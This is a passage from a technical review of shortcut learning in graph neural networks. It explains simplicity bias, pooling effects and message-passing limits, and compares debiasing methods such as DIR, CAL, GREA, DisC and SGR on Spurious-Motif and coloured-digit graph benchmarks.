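The paper's experiments use images. In its version of coloured MNIST, the task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The colour agrees with the label in 90% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test set. Ordinary training scored 91.1% on the training set and 23.7% on the test set, while a network trained on grey images scored 73.0%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because colour is right 85% of the time in training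 and the digit at most 75%, so a network that minimises its average loss should prefer colour. The loss of accuracy on Fan and colleagues' graphs is harder to explain, because the labels there contain no deliberate errors.

An experiment in *Gradient Starvation* gives more direct evidence about the mechanism. It adds a penalty on large scores, which keeps the network from becoming very confident about any example, so examples that the colour already explains still help it learn other features. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The network still used the colour but also learned the digits. The figure is probably somewhat high because the researchers tuned all the methods on the test environment.

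The same arithmetic can also explain how a network might recover from the shortcut. In the worked example at b = 0.9, the conflicting graphs supply 50 of the 500 units of pull at the start and 90 of the 180 after the classifier has fitted the shortcut. Their pull nearly doubles, and their share of the total grows from 10% to 50%. *When Data Imbalance Helps* argues that this shift can be enough for capable models to overcome their preference for the shortcut. Whether starvation or recovery follows probably depends on whether the network can learn the causal feature from the conflicting examples before it memorises them.

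### Simplicity bias

These accounts depend on the assumption that one feature is easier to learn. Fan and colleagues explain that a background usually has a simpler structure than a digit, so using it lowers the loss very quickly. This is an example of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit data with simple functions.

Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe learning as compression, in which a learner minimizes the length of its rule plus the length of the corrections the rule needs on the training data. A more complex rule reduces this total only if it shortens the corrections by more than it adds in length, so learners should move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the dataset grows. In their tests on a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks made the same progression as the best possible compressor.

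For two classes, correcting a rule that is right with probability b takes about 0.72 bits per example at b = 0.8, 0.47 at b = 0.9 and 0.29 at b = 0.95. If the causal rule needs no corrections, a learner at b = 0.95 needs about 2.5 times as many examples as one at b = 0.8 before switching to the causal rule saves bits overall. These numbers come from the theory, not from the experiments of Kasetty and colleagues, but they are another reason why a fixed set of 10,000 graphs may suffice at one bias degree and not at another.

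Simplicity bias is not a fixed property of gradient descent. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on collages that join a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. Both tiles indicated the label during training. A network with the standard ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, relied on the digit alone and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative.

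Teney and colleagues then learned new activation functions, choosing them by how well the networks did on validation data in which only one tile was informative. Changing only the activation function could shift the networks' preference towards either tile. With enough training, however, the networks returned to relying mainly on the simpler features. The experiment used fully connected networks, so it is unclear how far the results apply to message passing.

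That drift differs from the worked example, in which longer training helps, because neither the collages nor ER-color contain conflicting training examples. With b = 1, the training signal for the causal feature shrinks to zero as the network becomes confident, and no amount of further training corrects the shortcut. Younesian and colleagues likewise switched off early stopping, reasoning that it hides part of a network's reliance on shortcuts.

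### How pooling favours the base

Pooling in a graph network can make the base a stronger signal than the motif, because most of the pooled vectors come from the base. In a thirty-node graph containing a five-node house, base nodes outnumber house nodes 25 to 5. If each base node is as informative about the base as each house node is about the motif, the shortcut signal is five times as strong as the motif signal. In terms of the worked example, a is 5, and at b = 0.9 the classifier initially fits the shortcut 25 × 0.8 = 20 times as fast as the motif. Summing the vectors instead of averaging them leaves the ratio unchanged. This calculation is idealised, since real node vectors will not be equally informative.

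Kumar and Ramaswamy (2024), in *Graph Classification with GNNs*, tested how pooling affects accuracy on graphs larger than those used in training. They generated 12 × 12 grids with randomly coloured nodes and trained networks to detect a chain of three neighbouring nodes coloured orange, blue and green. A GCN with mean pooling scored 99.8% on new grids of the same size but only 51.7% on 13 × 13 grids. On the larger grids, the GCN scored 99.1% with maximum pooling, which keeps the largest value in each position, and 98.6% with attention pooling, which learns how much weight each node gets.

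Dilution alone hardly explains such a collapse, because the chain's share of the nodes falls only from 2.1% to 1.8%. The mean-pooled network had probably learned a narrow threshold on the average, so that even a slight change in graph size was enough to make it misclassify graphs.

Kumar and Ramaswamy also tested which rule the network learns. Every training graph either contained the connected chain or lacked at least one of its three colours, so a network could classify them all correctly by checking for the chain or just for the colours. They then tested the networks on 10,000 grids that contained all three colours on nodes that did not touch. The GCN with mean pooling classified all of them as containing the chain, while the GCN with attention pooling classified 9,940 as not containing it.

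Raising a "temperature" that evens out the attention weights gradually turns attention pooling into mean pooling. At temperatures of 1, 4 and 10, the network classified fewer than 5% of the unconnected grids as containing the chain. At 300, where attention is almost a plain average, it did so for 9,997 of 10,000. Because only the pooling changed, this is good evidence that averaging favours scattered nodes over connected patterns. The effect was weaker in molecules with planted patterns. With mean pooling, the network treated unconnected nodes as the pattern in 86% of cases on the ZINC dataset and in about a third on Tox21, a set of toxicity tests.

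Better pooling does not remove the effect of bias. ASAP, which merges nodes into clusters step by step, behaved much like attention pooling on the grids. On SPMotif-Struc, Chen and colleagues measured its accuracy at 64.9% without bias and 57.3% at b = 0.9. Both scores are higher than with ordinary training, but accuracy still fell by nearly eight points, and results varied by more than ten points between runs. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, ASAP ended at 31.8%, slightly below the ordinary network.

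### Structure that the task does not need

Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, tested whether networks ignore edges that carry no information. In their two-class task, the edges are random and the label depends only on the sum of the node features. The network has separate weights for a node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors, so it could ignore the edges by setting the neighbour weights to zero. It scored 94.5% with the random edges and 97.5% when the researchers removed all edges before training. It also did better without edges on two real datasets, one of proteins and one of enzymes.

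The theory explains why the neighbour weights do not vanish. For a single layer with sum pooling, the output is

w₁ · Σ x_i + w₂ · Σ deg(i) x_i,

where x_i is the feature vector of node i and deg(i) its number of neighbours. Among the solutions that fit the data, gradient descent tends towards one with small weights overall. If every node has r neighbours, the second sum is r times the first, and the cheapest solution sets w₂ = r · w₁. With ten neighbours per node, about 99% of the output then comes through the edges, although the task does not need them.

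A shortcut that always agrees with the label would benefit in the same way. In the solution with the smallest weights, two redundant signals contribute to the prediction in proportion to the squares of their strengths, so a signal five times as strong as the other contributes 25/26 of the total.

In this model, relying on edges does no harm as long as all nodes have the same number of neighbours, even if that number changes in the test graphs. But Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that it can do harm otherwise. For some pairs of graph distributions, a linear network trained on unlimited data from one has an error of at least 25% on the other, although the labelling rule never uses the edges. The edges in these experiments are uninformative rather than misleading, so the three-point loss is weak evidence of how large a shortcut's effect is. The results do show that a graph network may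 keep using an input it doesn't need.

### What message passing cannot count

Message passing also limits which motifs a network can recognise. Two separate triangles and a hexagon both have six nodes with two neighbours each. If every node starts with the value 1 and adds its neighbours' values to its own in each round, all the nodes go from 1 to 3 to 9 in both cases, so the pooled values are the same after every round. More complex update functions do not help, because every node still receives the same messages.

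*Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (2020) proposed measuring a network's power by the patterns it can count. *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation* (2025) summarises the current limits. Standard message passing cannot count any pattern of three or more nodes across a whole graph if copies with extra edges between their nodes are excluded. Even some stronger networks, which process a separate subgraph around each node, cannot count cycles of more than four nodes, such as six-atom carbon rings.

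Such limits would favour a shortcut if the network could recognise the base but not the motif. Kumar and Ramaswamy object that the theorems concern the worst case, and that a network that fails on some distribution of graphs may still succeed on the graphs in a given task. Their networks detected a three-node chain almost perfectly. The motif benchmarks don't require counting either. A house has two nodes with three neighbours, whereas every node in a cycle has two, and the random node features break symmetries like the one between the triangles and the hexagon. The ordinary network that reached 88.7% on shuffled data could evidently tell most of the graphs apart.

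Wu and colleagues came close to testing this directly by including the Graph Substructure Network (GSN), which adds counts of small substructures to ordinary message passing and so removes part of the limit. Its accuracy was about the same as ordinary training's without bias (43.2%) but five points lower at b = 0.5 (34.7%). The added counts may have made the shortcut easier to read, since they describe bases as well as motifs: a ladder contains many squares and a tree contains none. This remains uncertain because the scores are close to chance and the networks may have had too little training.

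## Recombining causal parts with other graphs' backgrounds

Replacing the tree base attached to a house motif with a wheel does not change the graph's label. Several training methods use this by splitting each training graph into a candidate causal subgraph and a background, pairing the candidate with backgrounds from other graphs, and training the network to predict the label of the graph that supplied the candidate. If the split is correct, recombination removes the shortcut. At b = 0.9, the base matches the motif in 90% of the original training graphs but in only a third of the randomly recombined ones, while the motif still determines the label in all of them.

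In causal theory, such a replacement is an intervention, written do(S = s). The method sets every graph's base to s instead of observing which bases occur with which motifs. DIR, which Wu and colleagues published together with Spurious-Motif, was an early graph method of this kind.

### From edge scores to a joint prediction

DIR processes the training graphs in five steps:

1. A GNN computes a vector z_i for every node i. The edge between nodes i and j gets the score σ(z_i · z_j), which lies between 0 and 1.
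2. The fraction r of edges with the highest scores becomes the candidate causal subgraph. The remaining edges become the background.
3. The backgrounds go into a memory bank, from which DIR draws replacements.
4. Another GNN encodes candidates and backgrounds separately. One classifier computes a score per class from the candidate, ŷ_c, and another does the same from the background, ŷ_s.
5. DIR multiplies the two outputs class by class to get the joint prediction, ŷ = ŷ_c ⊙ σ(ŷ_s).

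The two parts meet only in these class scores, so DIR never has to construct a graph in which a house is attached to a wheel. Suppose that for a house the candidate scores are 2 for "house" and 1 each for "cycle" and "crane". The background then changes the result as follows (the probabilities come from the usual softmax function):

| Background | σ(ŷ_s) for house, cycle, crane | Joint scores | Probability of "house" | Loss |
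|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2, 1, 1 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Tree, which indicates "house" | 0.88, 0.12, 0.12 | 1.76, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Wheel, which indicates "crane" | 0.12, 0.12, 0.88 | 0.24, 0.12, 0.88 | 0.26 | 1.33 |

The loss is small when the background already predicts the correct label and large when it predicts a wrong one, so training concentrates on the misleading pairs. In the wheel example, the correction mostly lowers the candidate's score for "crane". The score for "house" rises only slightly because the multiplication also shrinks its gradient.

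The background classifier learns to predict the true labels from the original backgrounds. Its loss updates only its own weights, so it does not train the shared encoder to detect bases. At test time, DIR discards the background and predicts from ŷ_c alone.

### Mean and variance of the risk

For each background s, DIR computes the risk R(s), the average loss when every candidate is paired with s. It then minimises

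mean of R(s) + λ · variance of R(s), both taken over the backgrounds s.

The reasoning is that a prediction based on the true causal subgraph should be equally good with every background, so the variance in its performance should be zero.

For example, suppose that six of ten training graphs are houses, two are cycles and two are cranes. If the selected edges look alike in every graph, everything informative is in the background, and the joint prediction depends on which background DIR inserts. With a background from a house graph, the network predicts "house" with probability 0.9 and each other class with probability 0.05. The loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 when the prediction is correct and −ln 0.05 = 3.00 when it is wrong. With the correct split, the network gives the right motif a probability of 0.9 regardless of the background.

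| Source of the inserted background | Risk, wrong split | Risk, correct split |
|---|---|---|
| House graph (6 of 10 backgrounds) | 1.26 | 0.11 |
| Cycle graph (2 of 10) | 2.42 | 0.11 |
| Crane graph (2 of 10) | 2.42 | 0.11 |
| Mean | 1.72 | 0.11 |
| Variance | 0.32 | 0 |

The variance is high here only because some classes are more common than others. If the motifs were equally common, the split would be just as wrong, but every background would give a risk of 2.03 and the variance would be zero, so only the mean would penalise the error. The motifs in Spurious-Motif are equally common, but its backgrounds differ in size and in how clearly they indicate a class, so some variance probably remains.

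Wu and colleagues also give the variance term a small weight on Spurious-Motif. They set λ to 0.01, so the term would add 0.003 to the mean of 1.72 in the example. On their other datasets λ ranges from 0.0001 to 100, and accuracy drops sharply if λ is too large.

### DIR's results

Wu and colleagues report these accuracies on Spurious-Motif:

| Method | Balanced | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
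| ERM | 43.0% | 39.7% | 38.9% | 33.6% |
| DIR without the variance term | 45.9% | 43.8% | 42.7% | 37.1% |
| DIR | 47.0% | 45.5% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

At b = 0.9, DIR scores 6.3 points higher than ERM, and more than half of this gain remains without the variance term. DIR also leads by 4.0 points in the balanced setting, where there is no planted shortcut, so only about two of the 6.3 points appear as the bias grows. This may understate the benefit, because ERM is already at chance and can hardly fall further.

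At b = 0.9, DIR's Precision@5 is 0.19, compared with 0.13 for an attention network. DIR ranks edges better than that baseline, but on average fewer than one of its five highest-ranked edges belongs to the motif, so it does not isolate the motif.

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, retested DIR with a GIN. They measured how well DIR ranked edges by the AUC, the probability that a random motif edge ranks above a random non-motif edge. A random ranking has an AUC of 50%.

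| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, plain GIN | 39.9% | 39.0% | 38.6% |
| Accuracy, DIR with GIN | 45.5% | 41.1% | 37.6% |
| AUC of DIR's edge ranking | 78% | 78% | 49% |

In this test, DIR found the motif fairly well up to b = 0.7 but did no better than chance at b = 0.9, where its advantage in accuracy also disappeared. Fan and colleagues likewise measured DIR at about chance level in their own experiments.

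Even when DIR splits a graph correctly, it is limited by its memory bank, which contains only training backgrounds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DIR may fail on unseen backgrounds and suggest adding likely patterns, such as star-shaped bases, by hand. On Spurious-Motif, the bank also lacks the large bases that appear in the test set.

### Recombining vectors in CAL and GREA

Two other methods recombine the pooled vectors of the parts instead of their class scores. *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (Sui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Causal Attention Learning (CAL), and *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced GREA.

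| | DIR | CAL | GREA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Hard selection of edges | Soft weights on nodes and edges | Soft weights on nodes |
| Recombination | Multiplies class scores | Adds pooled vectors | Adds pooled vectors |
| Training target for the background alone | True label | Equal probability for every class | None |
| Additional penalty | Variance of the risk | None | Deviation from an expected causal share |

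CAL derives its pairing from a formula called backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(C)) = Σ P(Y | C, s) · P(s), summed over the backgrounds s.

The formula weights each background by how common it is overall, not by how common it is with a particular motif. In the house example, trees, ladders and wheels each count for a third instead of 90%, 5% and 5%. CAL approximates the sum by adding the background vector of a random graph to each causal vector. Its loss has three parts:

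L = L_sup + λ₁ · L_unif + λ₂ · L_caus

L_sup trains the causal vector to predict the label, and L_caus does the same for the recombined vectors. L_unif pushes the prediction from the background alone towards equal probabilities for all classes.

*A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (Yin, Qu and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption behind L_unif that the background has no predictive power. For example, they say molecular weight correlates strongly with toxicity without causing it. If a method ignores such correlations, the network may assign everything that predicts the label to the causal part. The objection also applies to planted shortcuts. At b = 0.9 the base predicts the label in training, so a network can reduce L_unif by moving base edges into the causal part. Yin and colleagues instead reward accurate predictions from the background. They also extend random pairing to numerical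 labels by training the recombined vector to resemble the original graph's vector more than other graphs' vectors.

GREA assigns each node v a probability m_v of belonging to the causal part. If h_v is the node's vector, the two parts of a graph are

causal vector: Σ m_v h_v

background vector: Σ (1 − m_v) h_v.

GREA adds the causal vector of each graph to the background vector of every other graph in the batch. A batch of 32 graphs therefore gives 31 extra examples per graph, each requiring only one vector addition. The loss combines the error on the causal vector alone, the error on the recombined vectors, and a penalty when the average m_v deviates from a chosen share γ. GREA alternates between training the predictor and training the part of the network that splits the graphs, and it applies the penalty only when training the latter.

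This way of saving computation does not fully separate the causal part from its original background. GREA computes the node vectors on the whole graph, so the vectors of a house's nodes already contain messages from the tree attached to it. Adding a different background vector does not remove these messages. CAL computes each part's vector from the masked graph, which should reduce this leakage.

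Sui and colleagues tested CAL on 8,000 synthetic graphs with four motifs and two kinds of base. The accuracies on an unbiased test set were:

| Network | Unbiased training, plain | Unbiased training, with CAL | b = 0.9, plain | b = 0.9, with CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 90.9% | 95.1% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| GIN | 96.7% | 96.9% | 89.6% | 95.3% |
| GAT | 92.7% | 96.7% | 87.6% | 92.6% |

These gains are consistent, but b has a different meaning here. It is the share of houses attached to trees, while each of the other three motifs is attached to a tree with probability 1 − b. The dataset is unbiased at b = 0.5. At b = 0.9, a classifier that uses only the base does best by predicting "house" for trees and any one of the other motifs for the remaining graphs. This is correct for 45% of the training graphs, compared with 90% in Spurious-Motif. The shortcut is therefore much weaker, which helps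 explain why ordinary training loses only five to seven points.

When Sui and colleagues paired each causal vector with its own background instead of a random one, accuracy fell markedly but stayed above a plain GCN's. On six common molecular, protein and social datasets, CAL gained about one point or less in most cases, well within the variation between test folds.

Liu and colleagues tested GREA on data with no planted shortcut. They predicted four polymer properties and seven kinds of molecular labels, mostly from small datasets, and GREA had the highest average score on all eleven. With a GCN, GREA explained 94% of the variance in the oxygen permeability of polymers, using 595 graphs. Without background replacement it explained 46%, though this figure varied greatly between runs. DIR explained 14% on the same task, and 92% after Liu and colleagues added their form of replacement. Replacement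 also helped GREA predict the glass transition temperature of polymers, but it made little difference on the toxicity datasets Tox21 and ToxCast.

These results show that recombined examples can help when data are scarce. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts because Liu and colleagues split the polymer data at random and did not include an ordinarily trained GCN or GIN in their main comparison.

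### The cost of a fixed causal share

Wu and colleagues prefer the smallest subgraph that satisfies their conditions. Finding it is computationally intractable in general, so DIR instead selects a fixed fraction r of each graph. They set r to 0.25 on Spurious-Motif, 0.6 on graphs made from sentences, and 0.8 on superpixel digits and HIV molecules, where the "causal part" is therefore most of the graph.

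DIR keeps a fixed fraction r of each graph's edges as causal. If the motif makes up a fraction ρ of the edges, DIR misclassifies at least a fraction |r − ρ| of all edges, even if it ranks them perfectly. In a graph with 16 edges, r = 0.25 keeps only four, so at least two of a house motif's six edges enter the memory bank as background. DIR then pairs them with causal candidates from other classes. In the large test graphs of Spurious-Motif, the same r makes DIR keep many base edges as causal.

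Real causal parts also vary in size. Miao and colleagues point out that the groups that make a molecule less soluble range from a single chlorine atom to large carbon structures, and that one molecule may contain several scattered groups. On superpixel digits, which also vary in size, DIR's edge ranking had an AUC of 32%, worse than a random ranking. DIR's accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 95.7% for a plain GIN. The fixed fraction may not be the only reason for these poor results, because the AUC depends on how DIR orders the edges, not on where it cuts the list.

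Soft weights make the choice less critical. Liu and colleagues found that GREA's results on two polymer datasets hardly changed over a wide range of γ. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) also reports no significant effect on three datasets from varying r, the fixed fraction of edges its method still selects, although too low a value cuts off part of the causal subgraph. A term in the method pushes the weights of some selected edges towards zero, so r acts more like an upper limit.

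### How an early mistake reinforces itself

In all three methods, the label stays with the candidate part. If the network selects the base by mistake, recombination therefore preserves the shortcut and breaks the causal link. For Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, the share of training graphs in which each part indicates the right label is:

| Training graphs | Motif | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 90% |
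| Recombined, correct split | 100% | 33.3% |
| Recombined, reversed split | 33.3% | 90% |

This mistake is likely early in training if the base is easier to learn than the motif. The selector, which picks edges, and the predictor, which assigns labels, then adapt to each other. A predictor trained only on bases is right on 90% of the training graphs when given their bases, but does no better than chance when given motifs. Switching to the motif would therefore increase the loss at first, so training keeps the selector on the base.

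*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes the same trap in text classification and calls it "interlocking". In its example, a selector starts with the less informative of two sentences and keeps choosing it because the predictor has learned to use only that one. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) explains that even a better selection can raise the loss if the predictor has not been trained on it.

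DIR's training curves suggest that the method has little time to correct such an error. Wu and colleagues observed that the selected subgraphs change mainly in an initial stage and are close to their final form midway through training. After that, training mostly improves the predictor. Settling early is an advantage only if the selected subgraphs are good.

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves that a reversed split destroys the causal correlation in a simple family of graphs, and tests GREA and CAL on such graphs. The first two columns give the strength of the causal correlation and of the shortcut in training.

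| Causal correlation | Shortcut | Plain GNN | GNN that selects a subgraph, ordinary training | GREA | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 77.3% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 77.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 75.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% | 63.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 51.4% | 53.4% | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 42.7% | 38.3% | 39.0% | 46.2% |

GREA beats the plain network when the causal correlation is stronger, but so does a network that selects a subgraph without recombining, so the gain probably comes from the selection. When the shortcut is stronger, GREA does slightly worse than the plain network. CAL does better in the last row, but its results varied by four to nine points between runs.

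Recombination can work well if the causal part of each graph is known. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference*, tested six networks, including DIR, on synthetic graphs whose causal parts they knew. Adding a misleading background lowered accuracy, and replacing it with the same fixed background in every graph restored almost all of the lost accuracy. They then deliberately mislabelled a growing share of the background as causal, so that share was not replaced. Accuracy fell as the share grew, but less on Spurious-Motif than on graphs modelled on molecules and citation networks.

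## Learning the shortcut first, then removing it

Recombination backfires when a network learns an easy shortcut early in training. Another group of methods uses this early learning to identify the shortcut. These methods deliberately train one model to rely on the shortcut, then use what it learns to steer a second model away from that shortcut.

### The premise from image classification

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on handwritten digits whose colour almost always matched the digit. Classifiers trained to name the digit were 50.3% accurate on an unbiased test set, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased images. Those trained to name the colour were 99.97% accurate, compared with 100%. A bias therefore hurts only if the misleading feature is easier to learn than the right one.

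In the training curves, the loss on aligned images quickly falls to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting images rises at first and falls only later. The network's early mistakes are therefore mostly on conflicting images, and can be used to identify them without labelling the colours.

Nam and colleagues train two networks together. The first amplifies the biases it learns early in training, and the second gives more weight to the images the first misclassifies. With 99.5% of the training images aligned, this raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which requires a colour label for every training image, reached 59.7%.

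Reweighting makes the same few conflicting examples count more in training but adds no new ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, argue that variety among these examples is crucial. They encode each image as two vectors, one for its intrinsic features and one for the bias. Once the two are reasonably separated, they randomly swap bias vectors between images to create new conflicting examples.

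### How DisC works

Fan and colleagues carried both ideas over to graphs in their method DisC, and added an edge mask. Training has five steps:

1. A small two-layer network scores every edge from the features of its two nodes: c_ij = σ(MLP([x_i, x_j])). The edge has weight c_ij in the causal subgraph and 1 − c_ij in the bias subgraph. The same small network scores the edges of all graphs.
2. One GNN encodes the causal subgraph as a vector z_c, and another encodes the bias subgraph as z_b. A causal classifier and a biased classifier each receive both vectors, joined end to end.
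3. The biased classifier and its GNN train with generalised cross-entropy, a loss that favours examples they already get right.
4. The causal classifier and its GNN train with ordinary cross-entropy, weighted towards graphs that the biased classifier gets wrong.
5. In the second half of training, DisC also swaps bias vectors between the graphs of a batch.

Both classifiers take both vectors as input, but each classifier's loss updates only its own GNN. Otherwise, both GNNs would learn whatever helps either classifier.

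Generalised cross-entropy is

GCE = (1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss, −ln p. Its gradient is p^q times the ordinary gradient, so graphs with a low p lose influence. With q = 0.7, the value that Fan and colleagues use, an aligned and a conflicting graph might compare as follows:

| | Aligned graph, p = 0.9 | Conflicting graph, p = 0.2 |
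|---|---|---|
| Gradient factor p^0.7 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Pull on the right label's score, ordinary cross-entropy (1 − p) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Pull with generalised cross-entropy | 0.09 | 0.26 |

With generalised cross-entropy, the conflicting graph pulls 2.8 times as hard as the aligned one, down from eight times with the ordinary form. At a bias degree of 0.9, about 91% of the digit graphs are aligned. If all graphs had the probabilities in the table, the conflicting ones would supply 44% of the total pull with ordinary cross-entropy and 22% with the generalised form. The effect also reinforces itself, because a conflicting graph pulls less as its p falls. At a p of 0.01, its gradient factor is only 0.04, and it pulls less than half as hard as the aligned graph. The biased network therefore loses most of the pull that could have taught it to recognise the digits.

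The causal classifier's loss on each graph has the weight

W = CE_b / (CE_b + CE_c),

where CE_b and CE_c are the ordinary cross-entropy losses of the biased and the causal classifier. Suppose that the causal classifier is still undecided and gives the right label a probability of 0.5 in both graphs, for a loss of 0.69. The weights are then

aligned graph: W = 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.69) = 0.13

conflicting graph: W = 1.61 / (1.61 + 0.69) = 0.70.

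The conflicting graph counts about five times as much, and the 9% of graphs that conflict carry 34% of the total weight. If the biased classifier is more extreme, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the weights are 0.01 and 0.87, and the conflicting graphs carry 86% of the total. Exaggerating the bias helps because a weakly biased model hardly separates the two groups.

Swapping starts at epoch 100 of 200 because swapped examples only make sense once the vectors are well separated. In a swapped example, the causal classifier must predict the label of the graph that supplied z_c, and the biased classifier must predict the label of the graph that supplied z_b. For the causal classifier, colour and digit now match in only about one example in ten. The biased classifier is still trained on each colour with its usual label, so it stays biased. GREA and CAL also combine vectors from different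 graphs, but neither trains a component to rely on the shortcut.

### DisC on coloured graphs

Fan and colleagues compared DisC with the image method of Lee and colleagues, which they call LDD, after replacing its image encoders with GNNs. The main difference between the two is then the edge mask. With a GCN as the base network, accuracy on the unbiased test sets was:

| Dataset | Method | Bias 0.8 | Bias 0.9 | Bias 0.95 |
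|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST-75sp (digits) | LDD | 65.0% | 56.7% | 46.8% |
| | DisC | 82.6% | 78.1% | 63.5% |
| CFashion-75sp | LDD | 63.9% | 64.3% | 62.3% |
| | DisC | 66.9% | 65.3% | 63.9% |
| CKuzushiji-75sp (hiragana) | LDD | 42.4% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| | DisC | 55.5% | 48.1% | 36.6% |

On the digits, DisC beats the plain GCN by 32, 49 and 50 points, with the GCN's accuracy falling sharply as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.8, DisC reaches 82.6%, higher than the 77.3% that ordinary training reached on Gui and colleagues' digit graphs without any shift. The two sets of graphs differ, but the shortcut may do little harm to DisC at that strength.

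These gains are large partly because the GCN performs so badly. With GCNII, a stronger base network, DisC gains 10 to 20 points on the digits but nothing on the fashion graphs at a bias of 0.8. DiffPool, a pooling method that merges nodes into clusters and has no defence against bias, scores 73.8%, 66.5% and 47.1% on the digits. DisC with a GCN still scores 9 to 16 points higher.

When most of the colours were new, DisC with a GCN scored 82.7%, 77.7% and 65.5% on the digits at the three bias degrees, practically the same as with familiar colours, while the plain GCN did worse. This is good evidence that the causal classifier mainly uses the shape of the digit.

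The ablations support most of the design. When neither method uses swapping, DisC beats LDD in most cases. Swapping improves DisC, but it seldom helps LDD and sometimes makes it worse. Fan and colleagues explain that swapping poorly separated vectors only adds noise. Accuracy hardly changes as q varies between 0.3 and 0.9 but is lower at q = 0.1, where the loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy.

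It is less clear why the edge mask helps, since both subgraphs keep all the node features, including the colours. The mask alone therefore can't separate digit from colour, so much of the separation must come from the losses and the swapping. At a bias of 0.9, LDD without a mask raises the GCN's accuracy on the digits by 28 points, and DisC adds another 21.

One possible explanation is that weaker background edges keep colour from spreading to the digit's nodes, which makes its shape easier to detect. Consistent with this, Fan and colleagues ran a transfer experiment in which they removed the edges with the lowest causal weights, up to 60% of the total, and trained ordinary GIN and GCNII networks on the remaining weighted graphs. Both networks did better than on the original graphs, although every node kept its colour.

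### Why DIR scores at chance in the same comparison

DIR scores about 10% on the digits and the hiragana at every bias degree, which is chance for ten classes, and 12% to 13% on the fashion graphs. Fan and colleagues attribute this to DIR's use of ordinary cross-entropy to learn the bias, which doesn't fully capture a severe bias, and to its splitting every graph at a fixed threshold. These could explain why DIR fails to improve on ordinary training, but not why it does so much worse. The plain GCN also uses ordinary cross-entropy, and it reaches 50.4% on the digits at a bias of 0.8.

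A reversed split would explain more, because colour would then be the only useful signal left after recombination, and DIR would score 10% on the unbiased test set at every bias degree.

Alternatively, DIR may never have learned anything. It ran with the default settings from Wu and colleagues' own digit graphs, which may not suit the coloured ones. Accuracy on the biased test set would show which explanation is right, because at a bias of 0.9 a colour rule would score about 91% there and an untrained network 10%. Miao and colleagues measured 88.5% accuracy for DIR on digits without a planted colour, so it can learn digit graphs. Its chance-level scores here are therefore weak evidence against recombination in general.

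### Stopping early to capture the shortcut

*Learning from shortcut* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of learning more directly. Its method, shortcut-guided rationalization (SGR), trains an ordinary GNN for two or three epochs and then freezes it as a "shortcut guider". Because training stops so early, the guider's vectors should mainly encode the shortcut.

In the second stage, another network gives each node a probability of belonging to the causal part. Training lowers the mutual information (a measure of how much one variable reveals about another) between the causal part and the guider's vector, and raises it between the background and the guider's vector. Mutual information is hard to compute exactly for long vectors, so SGR minimises an estimated upper bound for the causal part and maximises a lower bound for the background. It also adds each causal vector to the backgrounds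 of other graphs, as GREA does, and penalises predictions that change with the background.

Yue and colleagues tested whether GNNs learn shortcuts first. They took 3,000 graphs with motifs and bases in balanced combinations and added 1,000 that all had a cycle attached to a tree. After two epochs, the loss on the added graphs was close to zero, while the loss on the balanced ones was still high. The pattern was the same when they replaced the trees with ladders and wheels.

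This shows that the added graphs are easy to learn, but not that the network learned them from the base alone. Two thirds of all tree graphs in this training set contain a cycle, so the best rule that uses only the base gives "cycle" a probability of 2/3 for every tree. That rule has a loss of 0.41 on the added graphs. To bring the loss close to zero, the network probably also had to use the cycle.

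Another of their observations is ambiguous in the same way. Plain GCN and GIN networks scored almost 100% on biased test sets and far less on the unbiased one. A classifier that uses only the base can score at most 90% on a biased set with b = 0.9, so the networks must also have recognised many motifs there. Some other difference between the test sets may have contributed to the drop.

On Spurious-Motif and on the cycle-tree data, Yue and colleagues report these accuracies with a GIN as the base network:

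| Method | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 | Cycle-tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GIN | 39.5% | 38.7% | 37.7% | 37.4% |
| DIR | 44.4% | 48.9% | 41.3% | 40.4% |
| DisC | 45.9% | 48.9% | 38.6% | 48.8% |
| SGR | 49.4% | 56.9% | 46.6% | 58.0% |

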